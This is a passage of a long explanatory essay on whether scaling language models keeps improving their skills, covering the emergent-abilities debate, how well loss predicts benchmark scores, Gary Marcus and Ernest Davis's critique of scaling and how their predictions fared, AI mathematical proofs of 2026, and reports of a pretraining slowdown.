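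Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an addition problem has a five-digit answer, and three successively larger models get each digit right with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average number of wrong digits falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. But if only fully correct answers get credit, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. This calculation, which is the same as for a task of five steps, assumes that errors in different digits are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this is untrue, but the calculation still reproduced the general shape of the published jumps.

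"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps disappeared when nearly correct answers received partial credit. A larger set of test problems also showed that the small models scored above zero even under strict scoring. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exactly matching answer, and the other only when the model ranks the correct option first.

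Wei and colleagues had already conceded part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models assigned more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they argued that strict scoring of long answers could not fully explain the jumps in scores, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks.

If strict scoring causes a jump in a model's score, a developer may be able to predict it by measuring partial progress. The jump still matters to users, since an accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit out of five. In such cases, a steady or even slowing fall in errors can produce a rapid rise in usefulness.

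### Jumps that survive better scoring

In later experiments, some jumps remained under gradual scoring. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 tasks and plotted the scores against loss. Scores from models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did about as well as a large one with the same loss.

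On eight tasks, scores improved smoothly from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school math problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Lowering a model's loss from 2.4 to 2.2 did not raise its MMLU score, but lowering it from 2.2 to 2.0 did. Du and colleagues still saw the change when they measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option, a measure with no pass mark. The 2.2 figure applies only to their data and their way of splitting text into tokens.

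Chance also affects whether a model learns a skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers hundreds of times, from different random starting points, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models had learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and others had not, with few in between. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump if one model happened to fail and the next largest happened to succeed.

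Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset part of it 80 times, each time retraining it on a mixture that was 10% MMLU questions. Some copies scored close to 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they had not learned to answer in the required format. The rest scored 25% or more. All the copies of a model three times as large learned the format. A jump in MMLU score can therefore come from learning the answer format as well as from learning the subjects tested.

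*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates which change inside a model causes a jump in skill. Transformers use attention to determine which earlier tokens affect each prediction. The researchers examined Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, training each size from ten random starting points. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all models with 160 million parameters or more did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

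The probability of the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply just as the model learned to attend to the relevant earlier tokens. When Baherwani and colleagues copied these attention patterns into a version of the model saved shortly before the jump, that version could immediately do most of the task. This is good evidence that the obstacle was learning which tokens to attend to.

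Models below a certain size cannot solve some tasks at all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a Transformer can solve only if it has enough layers, whatever the scoring method. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that gradual scoring smooths some jumps but not others.

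The dispute has therefore largely ended, with each side right about some cases. Strict scoring explains many of the published jumps, but individual models do acquire some skills abruptly, and the odds that a model acquires them rise gradually with its size. The evidence about chance comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models succeeded more reliably in those experiments, so bad luck is a weak explanation when a frontier model disappoints.

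### How well loss forecasts scores

A scaling law that predicts loss perfectly may still be a poor guide to what the next model can do if developers cannot predict task scores from loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied too much to show a pattern, showed no trend, or jumped.

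The choice of text for measuring loss can also change the result. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a conversational question-answering test. At the same loss, the models trained on RedPajama seemed to score better when loss was measured on C4, but those trained on C4 seemed to score better when it was measured on computer code.

Some of the irregularity comes from the experiments themselves. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer options. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models had too narrow a range of losses. The 39% therefore measures how often forecasts work under current practice, and Lourie, Hu and Cho expect that better methods might raise it. Scale may still help on an unpredictable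 task, since a sudden improvement also counts as unpredictable.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies one reason why multiple-choice scores are so hard to forecast. Suppose a model answers a question correctly, giving the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong answer 0.01, with the rest going to text that is not among the options. A larger model gives the right answer 0.04 and the wrong one 0.05. Its loss on the right answer is lower, at 3.2 instead of 3.9, but it gets the question wrong. A forecast of accuracy must therefore also predict the probabilities of the wrong options.

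The researchers measured the effect with five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On a set of difficult science questions, they first measured the probability of the correct answer among all possible continuations. It rose with computation, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the other options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. The correlations weakened further when they counted answers as simply right or wrong.

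Researchers disagree about whether equal loss means equal skill. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which models with identical loss differed substantially on downstream tasks. Du and colleagues found almost no such differences, but all their own models had the same data and design. In their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues adopt a rule, which they credit to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they learned from the same data, even when their size and design differ. Developers can use the rule to compare two designs, but not to forecast what a model will do at a loss no model has reached.

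Forecasts are more accurate under controlled conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark scores directly from the training budget, without using loss. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law. A developer who keeps the same data and recipe can therefore often forecast scores on familiar benchmarks.

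### Lower loss with lower accuracy

A model can even have a lower loss than another and make more mistakes. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, one of which is that the loss is averaged over all predictions. For example, a model copying a string of 1,000 binary digits might give the true digit a probability of 0.999 every time except once, when it gives it 0.001 and so makes a mistake. The loss on that digit is 6.9, but the average over the string is only 0.008, which is close to the minimum of zero even though the copy is wrong.

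Veličković and colleagues proved that if a model from a broad class of Transformers can confidently copy a long enough string, it will miscopy some other string that differs in as little as one digit, and the error will barely affect its average loss. They saw the same tendency in Google's Gemma 3 4B when they asked it to copy long rows of zeros ending in a one, though the results were noisier.

The other reason is confidence. Take a model that answers yes-or-no questions, is right a fraction a of the time, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. Its loss is

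L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 90% of the time with 99% confidence has a loss of 0.47, while one that is right 85% of the time with 85% confidence has a loss of 0.42. A developer who chose by loss would pick the less accurate model, because confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. For some purposes that would be the right choice, since the second model's confidence matches its accuracy.

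Researchers trained a model to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On strings of up to 16 digits, the lengths it had trained on, copies with lower loss tended to score better, with a correlation between loss and score of −0.94. On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was +0.31, so copies with higher loss tended to score better, and the copy with the best score had one of the worst losses.

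This is a small artificial task, and the strong correlation on familiar lengths fits the smooth curves that Du and colleagues found. Loss predicts skill least reliably when the test differs from the training data, as real work often does. None of these results is enough to establish Marcus and Davis's claim that loss fails to measure understanding.

### What a gain in skill costs

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord measures accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss and uses the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to calculate what raising it requires. The required computation grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the parameters as the 13th. Raising accuracy by 10% would thus take 6.7 times the computation (1.1²⁰). Ord notes that computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if its resource requirements grew so steeply.

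Ord adds that better algorithms do not change the pattern. Hestness and colleagues similarly found that better network designs did not make their curves steeper. Ord cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. He also points out that people become generally intelligent without reading an internet's worth of text, so a method with much better returns may exist.

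Ord's arithmetic is right for the scaling laws he uses, but those laws leave out the irreducible loss, so they understate how much developers gain from more computation. Under Hoffmann's constants, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the computation, which is still a large increase but far less than the million times that Ord found for halving the total loss.

An old forecast from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, shows how the same gains can look small on one measure and large on another. It projected that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would increase the share of AI-written programs that pass their tests from about 65% to 75%. A budget of $1 billion would raise the share to 80%, and $1 trillion would raise it to 90%. If failures were independent, the chance of getting ten such programs all correct would rise from 1% at $10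 million to 35% at $1 trillion. Record pass rates were already above these numbers when CSET wrote, because people had found better ways of using existing models.

The many-step formula makes it possible to compare returns in loss with returns in skill. Suppose that errors per step fall as fast as the reducible loss does under Hoffmann's constants, by about 30% for every tenfold increase in computation. A model that starts with tasks of 100 steps then improves as follows:

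| Computation | Steps completed with 50% success | Gain from the last tenfold step | Gain per extra unit of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | |
| 10 | 143 | 43 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 203 | 60 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 290 | 87 | 0.10 |

Each tenfold increase in computation now adds more steps than the one before, even though it reduces loss by less. But each extra unit of computation adds less than the last. For the value of a unit to rise, doubling the length of task a model can complete would have to make the model more than 90 times as valuable. Scaling can be profitable with a much smaller increase in value, since each gain only has to be worth more than it costs. Thresholds can help because some results are only possible above a certain level of spending. *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a $100,000 query that solves an open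 research problem when a $100 query cannot.

Task length has grown faster than this calculation implies. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in 2025 that the length of software tasks leading models could complete was doubling every seven months (cited by Sinha and colleagues). Ord uses figures from Epoch in which the combined growth of computation and algorithms is about 12-fold a year, or a little over fourfold in seven months. If errors had fallen only as fast as the reducible loss, task length would have grown by about 25% in that time. Either errors on these tasks fell much faster than average loss, or the models gained skill in ways that pretraining loss does not measure, such as through reinforcement learning.

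Slowing gains in loss are therefore a reliable sign of slowing gains in skill mainly when a task is short, the tester gives partial credit, and the model is already past any threshold. They are a poor sign for long tasks where every step has a definite right answer, because the error rate per step can keep falling toward zero, and these reductions compound over many steps. The compounding stops if some errors cannot be removed. If even 1% of steps depended on something no model could predict, more computation could not raise the length of task that a model completes half the time above 69 steps.

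## Marcus and Davis's case against scaling, and how its predictions have fared

Marcus and Davis object to what neural networks learn from examples, and their objection could be right even if the loss kept falling as predicted. They made part of their case together, in a 2015 review of commonsense reasoning, the 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, and tests of GPT-3 in 2020 and 2022. They jointly claim that more data makes a model more fluent without making it trustworthy. Marcus alone has claimed that deep learning is "hitting a wall", that scaling will never lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI as flexible as a human mind), and that the AI market is heading for a crash.

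The full argument runs as follows:

1. Neural networks generalise well only near the examples they trained on.
2. The world keeps producing cases unlike any earlier example.
3. More data therefore corrects particular errors without removing their cause.
4. A falling loss does not reveal the problem, because it measures the prediction of words and not comprehension.
5. Reliable AI therefore needs explicit symbols and models of how the world works, joined to learning.

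### Networks that could not copy odd numbers

The claim about generalising goes back to experiments from 1997, which Marcus (2018) recounts in *Deep Learning*. He trained small networks to output whatever number they received. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one input and one output for each digit, and trained the networks only on even numbers. They learned to copy those numbers and some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network returned 14 (1110). Adding units or layers did not help.

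The network failed because of the last digit. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last input and the correct last output were always off during training. Training changes a connection in proportion to the signal passing through it, so the connections from the last input never changed. The network learned to keep the last output off. Marcus calls the region around the training examples the training space. In his account, networks can fill in gaps within this space but cannot extend a rule beyond it.

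However, the rules "copy every digit" and "copy every digit but the last, then write 0" fit the even numbers equally well. These networks did not prefer the simpler rule, as people do. The experiment is good evidence of that difference, but weak evidence that no network could learn the general rule from more varied examples. Later results are mixed. Zhao and colleagues trained small Transformers to add, and some, but not all, learned to add longer numbers than any in their training. When Veličković and colleagues tested a model on strings much longer than those in its training, a lower loss no longer meant better answers.

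By 2018 Marcus could cite failures in larger networks. When Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test, such as one about a victory in a fictional football game, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. A system that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly up or down. Marcus also wrote that deep learning had little to offer for common sense, citing questions from his review with Davis, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. That judgment has held up poorly, since within three years GPT-3 gave reasonable answers to many of the much harder questions that he and Davis devised for it.

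### Unusual cases and the amount of data they require

Marcus accepted in 2018 that deep learning might be nearly enough in a world with infinite data, so his case depends on how much data unusual situations demand. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), he described a Tesla in "Full Self Driving Mode" that came upon a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road. The car recognised neither the person nor the sign, and the driver had to take over. Such situations form a long tail, in which each kind is rare but there are so many kinds that a car will keep meeting them. Marcus wrote in *Breaking news*, a 2024 post, that "there will never be enough data; there will always be outliers."

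The existence of outliers supports the argument only if the failure rate also falls slowly as data grows. Suppose a self-driving car mishandles one trip in 1,000, and its developer wants to reduce that to one in a million. If ten times the data halves the failure rate, the developer needs about ten halvings, and so about ten billion times the data, which makes the goal hopeless. If ten times the data cuts the rate to a tenth, a thousand times the data is enough.

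A long tail of rare cases does not by itself stop scaling from improving models. In the theory of Michaud and colleagues, loss follows a smooth power law because there is a long tail of rare skills, and larger models keep learning rarer ones. Marcus's argument therefore needs the stronger claim that networks learn unusual cases more or less one at a time, instead of finding rules that cover many at once. He does grant that current models are not lookup tables and can generalise to some degree, "but not enough", a threshold that depends on the task.

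The same post, which drew on a new study of how much data image-and-text models need, called driverless cars "still just demos". This was wrong at the time, because Waymo was selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. But Waymo had mapped those areas in advance, so its service only partly answers an argument about unfamiliar conditions.

### What a falling loss leaves out

In his 2022 essay, Marcus applied the argument to the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues. He objected that they had measured how well models predict words, which he did not consider the same as "genuine comprehension". He also argued that their laws were observations that might stop holding, like Moore's law, the trend in computer chips that had arguably slowed. He wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". As evidence, he cited DeepMind's work on models larger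 than GPT-3, in which scaling faltered on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper in which larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy.

In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus says he coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in this essay. But his 2018 paper opens with a December 2017 remark by François Chollet, a Google researcher, that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory". In that paper's first heading, Marcus also asks whether deep learning is approaching a wall, so that idea predates the essay too.

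Later in 2022 Marcus listed three ways scaling might end: too little data, too little computation, or important tasks that do not improve with scale. His example of such a task was understanding what people imply. For instance, answering "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves" means no. The best model in one study scored 80.6% on questions of this kind, and for most models size made hardly any difference. Marcus thought that a lasting limit of about 80% on even one important task might rule out scaling as a route to AGI. But results from a single set of models cannot show that a limit will last. Scores on the Word in Context test had also seemed not to improve with scale until PaLM.

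The objection about comprehension is harder to test. Du and colleagues found that benchmark scores followed loss closely, but Marcus also distrusts benchmarks, because a system can do well on them by shallow means. He had proposed more demanding tests in 2018:

- answering open-ended questions about any video, such as what the main character wants;
- solving school science problems that require inference beyond looking up facts;
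- learning one first-person shooter and then doing better at another with different images and equipment;
- building a tent or a set of shelves from instructions.

Without such tests, "genuine comprehension" could be whatever current models lack.

### Symbols joined to learning

A symbol, in Marcus's sense, is a pattern that stands for something, and a program manipulates symbols by applying fixed operations to variables. Given the equation x = y + 2, a program can set y to 12 and calculate that x is 14, even if it has never processed the number 12 before. Nearly all ordinary software depends on this ability, which the networks of 1997 lacked.

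Marcus proposes keeping neural networks but combining them with symbolic methods, because older symbolic systems were brittle and bad at recognising images and speech. Spelling correction is a simple example. A search company can learn common corrections from the many users who type "teh book" and then "the book". But Davis points out that Google also corrects "cleopxjqco" to "Cleopatra", although probably no user had ever typed that string. He and Marcus credit a mixture of methods.

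The Nautilus essay gives four reasons for such hybrids. Much human knowledge already exists in symbolic form, and relearning it all from examples would be wasteful. Deep learning struggled even with arithmetic. Symbols are more reliable for complex reasoning, and engineers can formally verify symbolic programs. Neural networks are black boxes, and developers often cannot explain their errors. Marcus's best experimental evidence was the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a contest to play a game that generates a new dungeon each time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by about three to one. This was one contest, but it suited his argument because no program could memorise the dungeon.

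He compares the combination to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two systems of thought, with language models as the fast, automatic system and classical AI as the slow, deliberate one. In the interview with Communications of the ACM, he adds that such a hybrid would not be enough, and that AI also needs to observe something and build a world model, a structured account of how it works.

### The GPT-3 tests

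In August 2020, Marcus and Davis tried to show directly that GPT-3 lacks comprehension, using prompts that each gave it the start of a short story or problem to continue. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts. He ran most of them twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing the continuation it rated most probable and once with some randomness. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 tests, which used about 80 different prompts.

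Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be difficult and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that the game continued sensibly and did not record how many they dropped. They then graded the answers themselves as successes (reasonable continuations), failures (clearly unreasonable) or flawed (nearly correct or barely possible).

In one prompt, someone pours a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice. The person has a cold, cannot smell the drink, and is very thirsty. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it, then wrote "You are now dead." When the added liquid was bleach, the drinker in GPT-3's continuation only went to hospital. Another prompt described a dining table too wide for a doorway. GPT-3 proposed removing the door, sawing the door in half with a table saw, and taking away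 the top half. With the other settings, it proposed taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success.

Marcus and Davis presented the results in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*, which concludes that GPT-3 learns how words relate to one another but nothing about the world. They wrote that a hundred times more input data than GPT-2 received "has helped, but only a bit", and that the same kinds of error remained.

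Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 six of the prompts the original had failed. It answered four correctly, one questionably and one wrongly. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) replied by running the whole set on the newer version.

| Grade | Share of the 157 tests in 2020 | Share of the 80 tests in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
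| Success | 45% (71 tests) | 50% (40 tests) |
| Failure | 45% (70 tests) | 40% (32 tests) |
| Flawed | 10% (16 tests) | 10% (8 tests) |

Davis and Marcus found the newer answers less bizarre, with subtler errors, but saw only a slight improvement on their strict scale. Some answers had become worse. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly worked out that six frogs on a log become seven when two leave and three join, but in 2022 it answered five. On the grape juice prompt, it now wrote that the drink would not taste great but would probably be fine, which they graded as flawed.

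### Objections about selection and prompting

Davis and Marcus correctly objected that Alexander had tested only earlier failures, so he could detect improvement but not decline. Selection also limits their own results, because they had removed the prompts that a version of GPT-3 handled well. They acknowledged this in 2020, calling their counts "essentially meaningless" and discouraging anyone from using the set to measure progress. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) described another collection as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically". He had left out about ten correct answers to one story.

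A few simple failures are enough to show that a system is unreliable, but showing that scale helped "only a bit" requires giving the same prompts to a smaller and a larger model and counting the results. In the comparison between 2020 and 2022, the success rates differ by about 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, so the true change could be anything from a moderate decline to a large improvement. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because Davis and Marcus did not know of, or control for, any difference in size between the two versions of GPT-3.

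The wording of the prompts matters too. A story in which someone absentmindedly adds a liquid to a drink and then cannot smell it sounds like a story about poison. GPT-3 was trained to produce likely continuations, and a death is a likely continuation of that story. Marcus and Davis anticipated this objection. When they told GPT-3 that some mixtures were dangerous and others were safe, and asked which kind this one was, it correctly chose "safe". They replied that a user cannot know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. This is a strong point about reliability, but it weakens the claim that GPT-3 knew nothing about the world. Their one successful rewording is only weak evidence that GPT-3 did know something, since a guess between two options is right half the time.

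Newer models' results on these prompts would do little to settle the dispute, because the models may have trained on the prompts and the critics' explanations of the right answers, both of which have been public since 2020.

### The predictions one by one

Marcus's writings from 2022 to 2025 contain forecasts specific enough to check, and some have done much better than others.

| Prediction | Made by | Verdict in December 2026 |
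|---|---|---|
| Models keep stating falsehoods confidently | Both | Borne out so far |
| Reasoning stays unreliable | Both | Failed in mathematics, unsettled elsewhere |
| Models keep mishandling the parts of images | Both | Unsettled |
| Rival developers end up with similar models | Marcus | Largely borne out by early 2025 |
| Progress from scaling stops | Marcus | Failed as a forecast of an early halt |
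| Reliable AI requires hybrids | Both | Unsettled |

A *hallucination* is a confident false statement by a model. In *CONFIRMED*, a post from November 2024, Marcus argued that hallucination has no principled solution in systems that learn only the statistics of language and have no explicit representation of facts. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) reported that Grok 3, which had used 15 times as much computation as Grok 2, gave him a description of an earthquake in Montana that had never happened. In July 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warned in Fortune (2026) that language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. These examples confirm that hallucination persists, but they cannot show whether the error rate stops falling as models grow, which one would need to know to confirm Marcus's explanation.

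Marcus also expected reasoning to remain a weakness as models were scaled up. In February 2025 he could still point to errors about which teams athletes had played for and when, and to Grok 3's occasional mistakes in basic mathematics. Since then, AI systems have solved research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. These results contradict any general claim that such systems cannot reason reliably over many steps, but they do not prove that the systems reason equally well where nobody can check the answer.

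For *images*, the question is whether a model can put parts together correctly, not just get the general appearance right. Davis complained in 2022 that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, was bad at the parts of objects and bodies. In 2025 Marcus found that Grok 3 could not correctly label the basic parts of a bicycle, and in The New York Times' *How to Rethink A.I* he still cited absurdly wrong drawings as evidence that models do not understand concepts. He chose these examples because they were failures, so they do not show how often such errors occurred or whether the models of late 2026 make them.

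Marcus's prediction that rivals would converge fared better. He reasoned that if scaling stopped giving the leader an advantage, several companies would reach similar results and compete on price. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, a post from February 2025, he noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had more or less matched OpenAI's o1 and forced OpenAI to cut prices. He acknowledged that he had not spelled out this prediction until 2023 and 2024. But rivals can converge without a plateau, because companies that use the same published methods and buy similar chips can stay close together while all of them improve. Marcus attributed the price war partly to everyone knowing "basically the same recipe". Similar scores can also hide large differences on long tasks, as they did in the adding test by Sinha and colleagues.

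Marcus expected the price war to have severe financial effects. In November 2024 he wrote that the bubble "may burst quickly", and in February 2025 he told readers to expect a major correction, "possibly soon". No such collapse had happened by December 2026.

Most people associate the 2022 essay with the prediction of a *halt to progress*. Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, points out that the essay appeared a year before GPT-4. Marcus has since said that he was agnostic about how many more leaps would come. He counts GPT-4 as the only one up to early 2025, and he took the reports of a slowdown in late 2024 as confirmation. But the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen faster since early 2026 than it did before, so even pretraining has not come to a lasting stop. Because the essay hedged its prediction with "perhaps", it cannot be refuted outright, and it gave no date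 or model size by which a reader could have judged it.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a demanding test of abstraction because a proof must cover every case, including cases unlike any example. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For nearly 80 years, mathematicians had believed that the best arrangements looked roughly like square grids. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus (2026) called the result "clearly impressive" and advised readers to look at the fine print.

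Another result that spring is harder to explain as a recombination of familiar examples. A language model solved an Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years. According to Physics World, language models had solved earlier Erdős problems with standard techniques, but this model took a different route from human mathematicians, who had started from probability theory. Its proof was correct and less than a page long.

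Long proofs remained a plausible limit. In the Fortune article of July 2026, Buzzard said that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, which takes hundreds of steps. Two months later OpenAI published a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. According to Quanta Magazine, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem. Smithsonian Magazine reports that they used a model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI checked their work in Lean, a computer language for verifying every step of a proof.

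With even a 1% chance of error at each step, a chain of 500 steps would be free of errors less than 1% of the time. The agents therefore either made far fewer errors or corrected them. Either way, the result refutes the strong form of the claim about abstraction, that systems built on deep learning cannot produce long, exact and new chains of inference.

A weaker form of Marcus's argument survives. The mathematician Diego Córdoba told Scientific American that he and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had originally developed the approach that the AI used. Marcus could therefore say that the system worked near its training examples, though much of human mathematics also extends existing methods. He could also point to Lean, a purely symbolic program that can reject a faulty step but does not by itself produce a proof. If the agents used Lean only at the end, it verified the proof but contributed no ideas.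 If they used it throughout, it also helped them decide which attempts to abandon, and the system looks more like the hybrid that Marcus recommends.

The proofs also provide little evidence about open-ended work. In February 2025 Marcus argued that reasoning models did best in mathematics and coding because developers can generate large amounts of verified data in those fields, and he doubted that the gains would carry over to the wider world. That argument predicts success in mathematics, although few people in 2025 would have taken it to allow for so much.

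Another of his old complaints, that networks are opaque, still applies. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the Navier–Stokes proof but have learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the text. This limits the proof's usefulness to people, but it isn't evidence that the reasoning failed, since a proof can be correct without being a good explanation.

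### What counts as scaling

Marcus's main reply to such successes is that they did not come from pure scaling, which he defined in his February 2025 post as adding data and computation to existing language models. Reasoning models also use reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer, and he argued that the need for these techniques confirmed what he had written in 2022. He conceded only that his 2022 essay "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work", referring to OpenAI's tool for searching the web and writing reports. He also argued in the post that even the latest systems still struggled, citing their invented numbers and reasoning errors.

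This defence narrows the original claim, and the narrower version has held up much better than the 2022 essay's title. The title was about deep learning, and a reasoning model is still a deep neural network that developers have trained further. By 2025 Marcus was writing in Communications of the ACM that the essay had addressed "pure pretraining scaling". The essay gives this reading some support, since it criticised the plan of simply gathering more data and praised AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, for joining a neural network to symbolic search. But it also suggested that "scaling limits in deep learning" might already have arrived.

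Marcus's New York Times essay of September 2025 narrows the claim further. "It now seems I was right," he wrote, because more data improves language models "only to a degree". This narrower claim is hard to distinguish from the diminishing returns along the scaling curve that Gwern said people in AI had always taken for granted.

Marcus also counts several recent methods as victories for hybrids of neural networks and symbols, which are known as "neurosymbolic" systems. In his 2025 post *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argues that the leading companies had adopted the approach they once dismissed. DeepSeek trained R1 partly with a rule-based program that checked its answers, but the finished model answers without that program, so it is a weak example of a hybrid. A better example is a model that writes a program and has a computer run it.

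A commenter in *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a Hacker News forum discussion of the post, called this a surrender. If access to the programming language Python makes a language model a hybrid, the commenter joked, the big AI companies had been "winning" by Marcus's standard since 2022. The underlying disagreement is about which part of the system does the abstract work. The computer runs the program exactly, as Marcus says symbols should allow. But the network chooses the variables and operations, and it learned to do so from examples, without the built-in machinery for symbols that Marcus had long argued for.

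Sutton, who argues for scale, interprets the same history differently. He treats search and learning as the two general methods that benefit from more computation, so a network combined with search is an example of his lesson. Marcus treats the same combination as a hybrid, and therefore an exception to scaling. Successes like AlphaGo don't show who is right, because each view predicted that such a system would work.

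In April 2026 Marcus still preferred spending another trillion dollars on "new, hybrid approaches" to spending it on language models. He has also begun to warn publicly about harm from AI. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports his view in October that AI will cost human lives and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety frameworks are enough. Davis has concentrated on testing. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tested GPT-4 with mathematical and programming tools on science problems, and in 2024 he tested ChatGPT on metre and rhyme.

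In 2024 Marcus complained that other approaches received "precious little investment", but that is no longer true. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from July 2026, describes large investments in world models, reinforcement learning without language models, and neurosymbolic AI. These projects could provide the comparison the argument has lacked if their developers train a hybrid and an ordinary network with the same data and computation, and test both on cases very different from their training data.

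## What the leading laboratories' training runs showed, 2022 to 2026

Until November 2026, laboratories published benchmark scores for their models but rarely the losses of the base models, so outsiders judged the dispute over scaling pretraining by leaks, prices and their own impressions. OpenAI and Anthropic have now published losses that outsiders can use to check those judgments.

In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI explained that it had fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of much smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this law to forecast the model's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The forecast was accurate, so scaling was still working as expected in GPT-4, and the dispute is about later models.

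### The slowdown reports of 2024

Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's Orion model had missed the company's goals and did poorly on coding questions unlike those in its training. Google's next Gemini model also fell short of internal expectations, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late. The same week, Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His remark carried unusual weight because he had co-founded OpenAI and had been one of the strongest believers in scale. But he had left the company earlier that year, so he may not have seen Orion's results.

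In December, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, he said the reason was that computation keeps growing while the supply of text does not, because there is only one internet. Such a shortage of text could exist even if the scaling law holds exactly.

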